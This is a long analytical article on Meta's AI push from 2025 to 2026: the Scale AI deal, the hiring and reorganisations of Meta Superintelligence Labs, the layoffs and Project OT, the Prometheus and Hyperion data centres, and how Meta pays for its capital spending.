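Scale's customers saw the risk immediately. Google, whose spending made up about 17% of Scale's revenue in 2024, had planned to spend about $200 million with the company in 2025. Within days of the news, Google was talking to Scale's competitors and planning to move all its key contracts, according to the report carried by Ada Derana. Microsoft was also backing away, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. These accounts came from unnamed sources, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment.

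OpenAI confirmed that it was withdrawing too, but gave a different reason. A spokesperson said the company had begun winding down the work before Meta's investment, because it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide, as Metz reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). The week before, though, OpenAI's finance chief had indicated that the company would keep working with Scale. Google had also been spreading its data work among more suppliers for over a year. The deal seems to have sped up an existing shift by developers to newer suppliers, such as Mercor, that specialised in finding experts.

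In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told staff in a memo quoted by GovTech that Scale had expanded its generative AI unit too quickly, creating "too many layers, excessive bureaucracy, and unhelpful confusion". Scale reorganized the unit's 16 groups into five. Droege's explanation did not mention Meta, but HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Scale hoped to win back customers that had "slowed down" their work with the company.

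TechCrunch reported in August 2025, citing several people familiar with the matter, that researchers in Meta's new lab also considered Scale's data poor and preferred its competitors Surge and Mercor. Meta denied that there was a quality problem. If the report is accurate, it is less likely that Meta invested mainly to secure a supply of data.

Scale has since moved towards building AI applications for companies and governments. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as its permanent chief executive. Scale AI (2026) listed BP and the Mayo Clinic among its new customers. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that the company expected applications to overtake its data business within 18 months.

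Scale's data business was still losing staff in early December 2026. Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves the leading AI developers, according to Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026), which cites a Business Insider report. Scale said it was still investing in that business and was reorganising the team to suit its customers. The company had about 1,300 full-time employees by mid-2026 and was aiming for revenue of more than $1 billion that year, about half of what investors had expected for 2025.

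The current value of Meta's stake in Scale is unclear. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a news item from 1 December, still gave $29 billion as the company's last confirmed valuation. Meta invested at that valuation, so the figure doesn't show whether Scale has gained or lost value since.

### The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg announced the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, which Fortune (2025) published in full. The division would include the Llama teams, the AI product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing fundamental research lab, along with a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang would lead the division as chief AI officer. Its stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone", where superintelligence means AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks.

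Under the plan in the memo, existing teams would continue working on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, which Zuckerberg said he was excited about. Meanwhile, a small new group would start research on models meant "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". Muse Wonder came out a little over 15 months later. If it is a frontier model, as Meta says, the company came close to meeting that schedule.

Zuckerberg named 11 recruits besides Wang and Nat Friedman:

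| Recruit | Came from | Work the memo credited |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning; the o-series models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and several reasoning models |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3 and smaller reasoning models |
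| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3; led work on synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Pretraining for Gemini; reasoning in Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference, the running of finished models |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for Maya, a voice assistant |

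Zuckerberg credited the recruits generously. He listed GPT-4o or part of it for five of the seven people from OpenAI, though hundreds of people worked on that model. Still, the recruits' experience matched Meta's weaknesses well. Most had worked on reasoning models, which Meta did not yet have, and several specialized in speech or images.

Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, was to lead the division with Wang and run AI products and applied research. He had advised Meta for a year and had also invested in Scale. The memo did not mention Daniel Gross, Friedman's partner in a venture capital fund, who joined Meta at about the same time to work on products. Gross had been running Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Meta had tried to buy that company, but Sutskever refused, according to a CNBC report quoted in ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence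 Labs, Continues AI Recruitment*.

To hire the two investors, Meta bought part of their fund. The Information reported that the price could exceed $1 billion, while Fortune cited reports of "billions". The purchase gave Meta indirect stakes in several AI start-ups, including Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, but no right to see their confidential information. As with Scale, much of the money bought assets, so not all of it was pay.

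In late July Zuckerberg named Zhao chief scientist of the new group, as Wagner reported in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (2025). Unlike Wang, Zhao had built leading models. Yann LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR.

### How much Meta offered

The best-known figure for Meta's offers came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In mid-June 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. He said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg's list of new hires included seven OpenAI researchers.

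Altman knew what his staff were telling him, but he also had reason to make Meta look desperate and its new recruits look greedy. According to The Verge, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, disputed Altman's claim at a staff meeting. Bosworth said that only a few people in senior leadership could get offers of that size, and that the money was a package of several things rather than a signing bonus. He rejected Altman's description of the offers more than the amount. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, publicly denied that they had received $100 million signing bonuses.

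A signing bonus is cash paid at or soon after the start of a job, although a contract may require someone who leaves early to repay it. Most of a large technology pay package is usually stock that the employee receives in instalments over several years. Its value moves with the share price, and someone who leaves generally loses whatever has not vested. The figures in headlines tended to be totals for all the years, and were sometimes calculated as if every performance target would be met.

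Three packages attracted particular attention because reporters attached names to them:

- Ruoming Pang, who ran the team building Apple's AI models, joined Meta in July 2025 for a package worth more than $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Stock made up much of it.
- Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher and start-up founder, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg, the New York Times reported. Up to $100 million of that could come in the first year.
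- Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, received an offer that the Wall Street Journal said could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Reaching that sum would have required top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Meta's spokesman called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch declined, then joined Meta that October on terms that are not public.

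None of these figures comes from a published contract. Deitke's figure, which averages $62.5 million a year, is the most useful guide to what Meta agreed to pay a researcher, because the report covered both a rejected offer and an accepted one. The $1.5 billion figure is the least useful, because it was the upper limit of an offer that Tulloch turned down, and Meta disputed it. No public evidence shows that these sums were typical of the people in the memo.

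### Was it worth paying so much?

The argument for paying researchers so much is that their pay is small compared with the cost of computing. Meta expected to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, mainly data centres and the equipment in them. If it hired 50 researchers at $100 million each over four years, they would cost $1.25 billion a year, or about 1.8% of the midpoint of that range. The hiring would pay for itself if it made the computing about 1.8% more valuable.

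That threshold is somewhat too low, because Meta also uses its data centres to run its apps and choose advertisements. If only a quarter of the spending went towards building AI models, the researchers would have to improve the value of that share by about 7%. Even that seems a modest requirement for people who can prevent a failed training run. Meta had just spent months training Behemoth, and if SemiAnalysis was right about the causes, a few better early decisions might have saved the model.

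Meta's accounts support the comparison. Meta (2025) reported capital expenditure of $17.01 billion for the second quarter of 2025, and stock-based pay of $4.83 billion for its entire workforce of about 76,000 people. On the July earnings call, however, management said it expected employee pay to be the second-largest source of cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because of the new AI staff, according to a summary by VectorShift.

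The Scale investment is harder to justify. It cost $14.3 billion, about a fifth of Meta's planned capital spending for the year. Meta received a stake in the company, but the price made sense only if Wang, the data or both proved very valuable.

The comparison also does not show that the recruits would improve anything. A researcher's record at OpenAI depended partly on colleagues, tools and unpublished knowledge that stayed behind. Meta could also have hired promising but less famous researchers, or promoted its own, for far less money.

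Critics also expected the money to damage morale. In a message to OpenAI staff that Wired published around the start of July, Altman wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and predicted that Meta's approach would cause deep cultural problems. He was trying to keep his own employees, so his prediction is weak evidence about morale at Meta. The risk was real, though, because MSL put the new hires in the same division as people who had built Llama for ordinary pay. The newsletter Newcomer had already reported much confusion among the AI staff about how the new arrangement would work, and the old and new teams later came into conflict.

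In May 2025, before most of the large offers, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Meta had kept 64% of recent hires over two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 67% at OpenAI. Meta may therefore have had to pay more because people were less inclined to stay. Some left despite the high pay. Wired reported in August that two of the new recruits had returned to OpenAI after less than a month, and more left later. Stock that vests over years encourages people to stay, but less so when a competitor is willing to replace the stock they would lose.

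## August 2025 to 2026: reorganisations, layoffs and departures

Wang reorganised Meta Superintelligence Labs on 19 August 2025, seven weeks after Zuckerberg had announced the division. The Information had reported the plan a few days earlier, describing it as Meta's fourth AI overhaul in six months, according to Reuters' *Meta plans fourth AI restructuring in six months, report says* (2025). "One more reorg and everything will be fixed," joked Mimansa Jaiswal, a research scientist at Meta, in an X post quoted in *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*.

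### Four groups under Wang

Wang told staff in a memo that the company needed to organise around "research, product and infra", according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, which drew on Bloomberg's account. Two of the four groups were for research, one to build the largest models and one for long-term work. The table is based on descriptions of the memo by ETCentric, Built In (*Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*) and The Verge (*What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*).

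| Group | Led by | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab ("to be determined") | Alexandr Wang | Training and scaling the largest models, Llama included, and trying new directions such as an "omni" model |
| FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) | Rob Fergus, with Yann LeCun as chief scientist | Long-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Getting models and research into Meta's consumer products |
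| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | The computing systems on which the other groups train and run models |

An omni model handles text, images, sound and video in a single network. Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher whom Zuckerberg had made chief scientist in July, directed research on new models. The group heads all reported to Wang (Fortune, 2025), including LeCun, who had founded FAIR in 2013 and was more than twice Wang's age.

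The new structure gave Wang the authority to settle research disputes, which SemiAnalysis thought nobody had held while Meta was training Behemoth. It was less certain that he had the judgment to settle them well, and he would have to rely on Zhao and the other recruits for that judgment.

### The October 2025 cut

On 22 October 2025 Meta told about 600 people in the division that it was cutting their jobs. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. They did not affect TBD Lab, which held many of the highly paid recruits, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). CNBC put the division at just under 3,000 people afterwards, so Meta had cut roughly one job in six.

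Meta made the cut without trying to reduce its spending on AI. AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that Meta was still hiring for TBD Lab when it confirmed the cut, and that it encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs at the company. Wang's memo gave speed as the reason. With a smaller team, Wang wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing". An unnamed source also told CNBC that Wang considered the unit bloated, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

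Arithmetic gives the memo's argument some support. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so cutting a team of ten by a fifth, to eight, reduces the number of pairs by more than a third, from 45 to 28. But this helps only where the people were deciding things together. If a FAIR researcher worked on a long-term project that TBD Lab never had to discuss, removing that researcher saved TBD Lab no conversations. It might have freed some computing power, but that is a different argument from the memo's.

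Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, posted on X that he and several members of his team were among those affected. In a later account of his year, Tian wrote that Meta had asked him in January 2025 to help rescue Llama 4. He had considered four possible outcomes for himself beforehand, and losing his job was not among them. His case suggests that the cut was not limited to people working away from the main models, though one case can't show how common this was.

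### LeCun's exit

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to found a company. He was leaving over a disagreement about what kind of system could lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun argued that learning to predict the next token gives a system fluency and a lot of knowledge, but no reliable grasp of the physical world and little ability to plan. He thought more data and computing power would not fix this.

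LeCun's alternative is a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next in an environment, often from video. The version he had developed at FAIR compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary instead of every pixel, because most visual detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. To plan, the system can try out possible actions inside the model and pick those whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

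TBD Lab existed to train and scale the kind of large models that LeCun considered a dead end, and Meta gave it priority for money and recruits. In the *Financial Times* interview of January 2026, LeCun also objected to the management. He called Wang inexperienced in research and in what attracts or repels researchers, and made clear that he did not expect anyone to tell him what to work on.

LeCun's departure was fairly friendly, at least in public. He thanked Zuckerberg for supporting the research and said that Meta would be a partner of the new company. The August reorganisation had left Meta's best-known scientist with a smaller lab and a boss whose main project he did not believe in, though he might have quit under any head of the division because his research was so far from Meta's products.

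### Recruits who left, and some who came

Within days of joining Meta, Zhao threatened to return to OpenAI and even signed the paperwork to do so, according to *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*. He received the title of chief scientist shortly afterwards. When Zuckerberg announced the title, he said that Zhao had been the lab's lead scientist from the first day and that the company was only making this formal, which may be true even if the title was also meant to keep him.

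Two other recruits had returned to OpenAI within a month. Ruoming Pang, who came from Apple, left for OpenAI after seven months, according to *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*, a June 2026 *Financial Times* article on FT中文网. On a normal vesting schedule, he would have given up most of his Meta stock.

Andrew Tulloch, the subject of the disputed $1.5 billion offer, told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving Meta, about eleven months after joining. He had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new open models and Muse assistant, according to a source cited in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Meta declined to comment, and Tulloch did not tell colleagues where he was going next, according to *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (凤凰网, 2026), which relayed the Wall Street Journal's report.

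Researchers also moved to Meta. Luke Metz, who had founded Thinking Machines Lab with Tulloch and others, left OpenAI for MSL in August 2026. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, confirmed the move with a source. The same month, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a start-up, and Barret Zoph moved from OpenAI to Google. Because researchers were changing employers this often across the industry, a list of people who left Meta is poor evidence of a problem specific to Meta. A retention rate for the whole 2025 intake would be much better evidence, but Meta has not published one.

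### Conflict with the rest of the company

In December 2025, the New York Times article *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025) cited two people who said Zuckerberg had housed TBD Lab beside his own office, behind glass panels, to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy. By June 2026 the lab had about 100 researchers, and anyone entering its area needed a special badge. FT中文网 adds that staff from other teams had occasionally tried to sneak in.

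The reported quarrels were mostly about priorities. In meetings in autumn 2025, Wang told people privately that he disagreed with Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, according to the New York Times report summarised in Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company*. Cox and Bosworth wanted the new model to improve Meta's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Both sides had a case. Advertising pays for the research, and a model that improves it earns money at once, but a team that stops to serve every product group may never catch up.

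Wang's relationship with Zuckerberg was reportedly strained too. Storyboard18's *Tensions rise inside Meta’s AI push as Mark Zuckerberg, Alexndr Wang clash* (2026) summarised accounts that Wang found the chief executive's close oversight stifling, and that some senior employees doubted Wang had the experience for the job. All of these reports rely on unnamed sources. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) covered a friendly joint interview the two men gave in October 2026, but they were promoting a new product at the time, so the interview is weak evidence of how they had got on the previous autumn.

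The people who had built Llama were resentful for a different reason. Wang suggested in public that his group had developed Muse Spark "from scratch", and some staff thought he had denied the Llama team credit for its work. The *Financial Times* article reports that the lab had difficulty writing an entirely new training codebase, and that Muse Spark drew on code and datasets associated with Llama 4. It also reports that Wang pressed for closed models, against Meta's open-source tradition, and put better models ahead of quick product releases in discussions with other executives.

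Meta responded to the article by saying that "Alex's record speaks for itself". Its statement cited the team he had recruited and the release of Muse Spark, but did not address the individual complaints. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, was impressed by how much TBD Lab had done in a short time and said that Wang "knows what he doesn't know". LeCun had said much the same about Wang in January, while criticising him. A former employee thought that Wang and Zuckerberg had set a low bar for the model.

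### The company-wide layoffs of 2026

The October cut affected only the AI division, but the layoffs of 2026 were spread across Meta. They began with smaller rounds. According to The Next Web, Meta cut more than 1,000 jobs in January at Reality Labs, which makes its headsets and glasses, and about 700 more in March across at least five divisions, including sales and recruiting.

On 20 May 2026, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff. It had announced the layoffs four weeks earlier, when it also said it would not fill 6,000 open positions. Two days before the layoffs, it told 7,000 employees that they would move to new groups working on AI products, as Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) reported.

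In the April memo, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), Meta's head of personnel, Janelle Gale, wrote that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making", but she did not name those investments. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to offset its heavy spending on AI. The layoffs would pay for very little of it. Analysts at Evercore put the saving at roughly $3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, while Meta planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. At the midpoint of that range, the saving would cover about eight days of that spending.

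In August, Reuters published *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. It described Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, which Zuckerberg and his senior executives had drawn up in January. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small groups of staff would supervise the agents. Executives explored cutting some teams by as much as 60%, in one wave in May and another in November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first wave, Zuckerberg stopped planning for the second.

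Meta confirmed the project and the 60% figure. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta said the figure applied to scenarios for certain teams, that it never intended to cut 60% of the whole company, and that the scenarios always included moving people to other work. So Meta has acknowledged that it restructured partly to have AI do work, and partly to pay for AI. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind.

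One possible reason is that the agents had disappointed. Bosworth posted in June that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026), which draws on the Reuters report. Some gap is expected, because much infrastructure work never produces a visible feature. The 40% rise in major technical and security incidents, and the 70% rise in the time staff spent on them, are harder to explain away. Meta declined to comment on the internal data. In July Zuckerberg told employees that progress in agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", and predicted benefits within three to six months.

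Morale fell meanwhile, with the share of favourable answers in Meta's staff survey dropping from 74% to 55%. Much of the staff's anger was about a programme that recorded US employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to teach AI agents to use a computer. Meta paused the programme in June. Twenty-six employees have sued, claiming that Meta's AI systems singled out people on medical leave for dismissal.

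The most unhappy group was Applied AI, an engineering unit Zuckerberg had set up in March under Maher Saba. By June it had 6,500 people, including many engineers Meta had moved from other teams to write tasks and puzzles as training data. Some called it "the gulag", and one employee took over a company-wide livestream to insult an executive, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*. The same month, Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had "made mistakes" in the overhaul, according to IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* (2026). Meta later let some of the engineers return to their old teams. Emily Dalton Smith, who led product for a related programme, AI for Work, left within months of her appointment, according to The News International's *Meta’s top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026).

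Zuckerberg told the remaining staff on the day of the May layoffs that he expected no more company-wide cuts in 2026, which did not rule out cuts to individual teams. Meta listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, but about 8,000 of them were leaving, which implies a workforce of around 67,500 after their departure.

Wang was still chief AI officer when Muse Wonder came out in October 2026, and TBD Lab was still the centre of Meta's frontier model work. He had added a safety team, known internally as TBA, for "To Be Aligned". Wang had authority over the models but not over everything Meta did with them, because Bosworth led the effort to remake the company's own workforce around AI.

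### Did the smaller teams help?

Wang argues that a small group of very good people moves faster than a large organisation that divides responsibility. The timing supports him. Meta's previous AI organisation had spent months on Behemoth and abandoned it. TBD Lab released a respectable model nine months after Meta founded the division, and a much stronger one six months after that.

It is hard to tell how much the new structure helped, because Meta changed nearly everything at once. It also hired researchers who knew how OpenAI and Google trained their models and spent far more on computing, and either change might have produced better models under the old structure. TBD Lab also had more support than its size suggests. Its 100 researchers could draw on Llama 4's code and data, and from March 2026 Applied AI had about 65 times as many people, many of them producing training data. That came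 too late to do much for Muse Spark, but it may well have helped Muse Wonder.

Giving one protected group the authority to make decisions probably helped, given what seems to have gone wrong with Behemoth. The evidence that the layoffs helped is much weaker. The October cut did not include TBD Lab, and nobody outside Meta has shown that the lab got more computing power or made decisions faster because FAIR had shrunk. The May layoffs came after Muse Spark and mostly affected other parts of the company.

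Critics of the cuts worry about research that takes years to reach a product. For example, FAIR researchers built the first LLaMA when few people at Meta were planning a business around language models. Cuts to FAIR in 2025 would hardly affect a model released in 2026. But Meta may have lost less than FAIR's reputation suggests, because research benefits a company only if the company uses it, and LeCun himself complained that the Llama teams had ignored FAIR's newer ideas.

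The next few generations of models should help to settle this. Much of what the recruits knew in 2025 was how their former employers did things, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. If Meta's gains came mainly from that knowledge, they should slow as rivals develop new methods, and Meta would have to keep hiring from them to keep up. If the new structure works, Meta should keep up using methods it found itself. A technical report as full as the one for Llama 3 would let outsiders check where the methods in the Muse models came from and how much computing power Meta needed to reach a given level of ability. If Meta needed far more than its competitors, that would suggest it lacked research they had, which can't be seen from benchmark scores alone.

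None of that would test LeCun's own programme. If world models matter as much as he expects, Meta will have lost its early lead in them to a company he founded, and the loss could go unnoticed for years while Meta's language models keep improving.

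## 2025 and 2026: data centres, their cost and what could repay it

Meta was also buying far more computing power while it changed its staff and structure. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre complex in New Albany, Ohio, according to *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta* (Nusca, 2026).

### Prometheus and Hyperion

Zuckerberg announced Prometheus, which Meta planned as a one-gigawatt cluster, on 14 July 2025, two weeks after founding MSL. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. He wrote that Prometheus was "coming online in '26" and that Meta was building several more sites on the same scale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025).

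Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* page tracks construction using satellite images, regulatory filings and the size of the cooling equipment. The Prometheus site is unusual in mixing ordinary data centre buildings, other companies' facilities and weatherproof tents, spread along the whole length of a business park. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates. IT power is the power used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling, and an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

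| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | What had started up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 76 MW | 87,000 | The first buildings |
| January 2026 | 368 MW | 419,000 | Most of the permanent buildings |
| 31 August 2026 | 471 MW | 536,000 | Four tents |
| 30 November 2026 (forecast) | 676 MW | 770,000 | Eight more tents |
| April 2027 (forecast) | 804 MW | 916,000 | Two buildings owned by Vantage |
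| July 2028 (forecast) | 1,022 MW | 1,164,000 | A third Vantage building and the last six tents |

Zuckerberg kept to the timetable in that much of the site was running in 2026. But Prometheus, where Meta trained Muse Wonder, was planned at gigawatt scale and had less than half a gigawatt of IT power at the end of August, six weeks before the model's release. The November figure is a forecast from early October.

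A lack of electricity seems to have delayed the site more than construction did. Five of the northern tents had roofs by January 2026 but were still waiting for power at the end of August, because Socrates North, the gas plant meant to supply them, was not yet running. A second plant, Socrates South, was running at about 69% of its 200-megawatt capacity. Epoch AI worked this out partly from infrared drone video, which showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside the plant.

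In January 2026 Meta also announced nuclear power deals with Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower to supply Prometheus, according to WOSU's *Meta secures supply of nuclear power to energize AI data centers* (2026). The energy data firm Cleanview puts Vistra's share at 2.1 gigawatts, from existing plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Oklo plans a 1.2-gigawatt campus that might start around 2030, too late to have helped with Muse Wonder.

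Hyperion, the planned successor to Prometheus, is in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, on a site more than three times the size of New York's Central Park. None of it was running in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, though several of its nine buildings were complete or nearly complete. Epoch AI expects 1,117 megawatts of IT power by the end of 2028 and 2,064 by the end of 2029. Both dates depend on when the local utility finishes its gas plants.

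### How many chips a gigawatt can run

A site's power supply sets a limit on the number of chips it can run:

number of chips = total power / (IT power per chip × overhead)

The IT power per chip includes its share of the servers and network equipment. The overhead factor covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's figures for August give 471 MW / 536,000, or about 0.88 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It lists the type of cooling at Prometheus as unknown, so the overhead has to be an assumption. At 25%, one gigawatt would run

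1,000,000 kW / (0.88 kW × 1.25) ≈ 909,000 H100-equivalents.

The number of physical chips would be much smaller, at about 360,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI thinks Prometheus uses Nvidia's B300, which does roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100.

When Prometheus reaches one gigawatt also depends on whether Meta is counting IT power alone or total power. If it means IT power alone, the site could run about 1.14 million H100-equivalents and, on Epoch AI's schedule, would reach the target in mid-2028. If it means total power, with the same 25% overhead, Prometheus would reach it in April 2027.

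Each gigawatt at Hyperion should provide more than twice as much computing as one at Prometheus, because Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have newer chips that use about 0.39 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

These figures don't give the amount of computation that went into Muse Wonder, which depends on how many of the chips Meta used for the model, for how long, and how close they came to their theoretical speed. If Meta had used all 419,000 H100-equivalents available in early 2026 for 90 days, at 35% of their peak 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, some 60 times as much as for Llama 3.1 405B. With a tenth of the chips, it would be about six times as much.

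The real number could be well outside that range. Meta can use the same chips for experiments, other models, and running finished models for users, and it can do part of a model's training elsewhere. Nusca names the site but doesn't say how much computation the training used. Without that figure, the size of Prometheus shows that Meta had the means to train a frontier model, but not how efficiently it did so.

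### What Meta is spending

Meta's capital spending was about $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025. The company expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026) reports that the upper figure is roughly double the 2025 total and exceeds every military budget except those of the United States, China and Russia.

Prometheus accounts for little of this spending. Epoch AI estimates that the part running in August cost $17.8 billion, about half of what Meta spent in the third quarter of 2026. The finished site, at $38.7 billion, would equal about 18% of Meta's capital spending for 2025 and 2026 together, and other companies will have paid for some of the buildings. Most of the money has gone to other sites and equipment, so at most part of the $145 billion can be counted as the cost of Muse Wonder.

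Until recently, Meta could pay for its building out of its own earnings. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. The table uses second-quarter figures from Meta (2026) and figures from Gerut (2026), *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Operating cash for the two third quarters is calculated from the other rows.

| Billions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
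|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 30.0 | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Capital spending | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

The quarter was Meta's first with negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012, according to a post by the market analyst Charlie Bilello cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026). Capital spending had risen 80% in a year, while the cash coming in had risen 9%.

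A legal settlement makes the quarter's profits harder to interpret. Xinhua's report *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) says that Meta took a charge of $9.89 billion for an agreement with US states over teenagers' mental health, and that its operating margin halved to 20%. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 35%, still five percentage points lower than a year earlier. The settlement probably contributed little to the negative cash flow, because Meta will pay the states over a decade and its operations brought in slightly more cash than in the previous quarter.

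### Where the money comes from

Meta says it will pay for its investments with operating cash, debt, partnerships and new shares, according to Eastmoney's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). At the end of September it had $82.45 billion in cash and securities and $80.92 billion of long-term debt.

On 26 October, two weeks after launching Muse Wonder, Meta began selling about $35 billion of stock (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion*, 2026). It raised the total to $37.5 billion the same day. The final amounts were $25 billion of ordinary shares and $12.5 billion of preferred stock that must later convert into ordinary shares (dpa-AFX, *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln*, 2026). The $37.5 billion would cover a little over three months of spending at the 2026 rate. Meta may not receive it all at once, because it is selling the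 ordinary shares through forward agreements, under which banks sell borrowed shares now and Meta later delivers its own shares and collects the money.

Meta may sell up to $60 billion more in stock from early 2027, in a new class of non-voting shares. EconoTimes reported in *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026) that Meta had not agreed terms for the sale. Non-voting shares let Meta raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. They would also give him a way to pay a possible California wealth tax, according to Almazora's *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (2026).

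The larger worry is that Meta has already committed to spend about $825 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg, mainly on data centres, other AI infrastructure and cloud computing. That is nearly six years of capital spending at the 2026 rate, and about four times Meta's annual revenue of $201 billion. Meta could cut back if the returns disappointed, but commitments this large would probably make that slow and expensive.

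### The comparison with the cloud companies

Other companies are also spending heavily. Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, expected capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If those totals include Meta, its share was about 18% in both 2025 and 2026, so doubling its budget only allowed it to keep pace.

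Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all run large cloud businesses that rent computing to other companies. If Google's own models disappointed, Alphabet could still earn money by renting its chips to other AI developers. Meta has no cloud business of comparable size and has commitments to buy cloud computing from others, so it has to earn most of its return through its own apps and agents.

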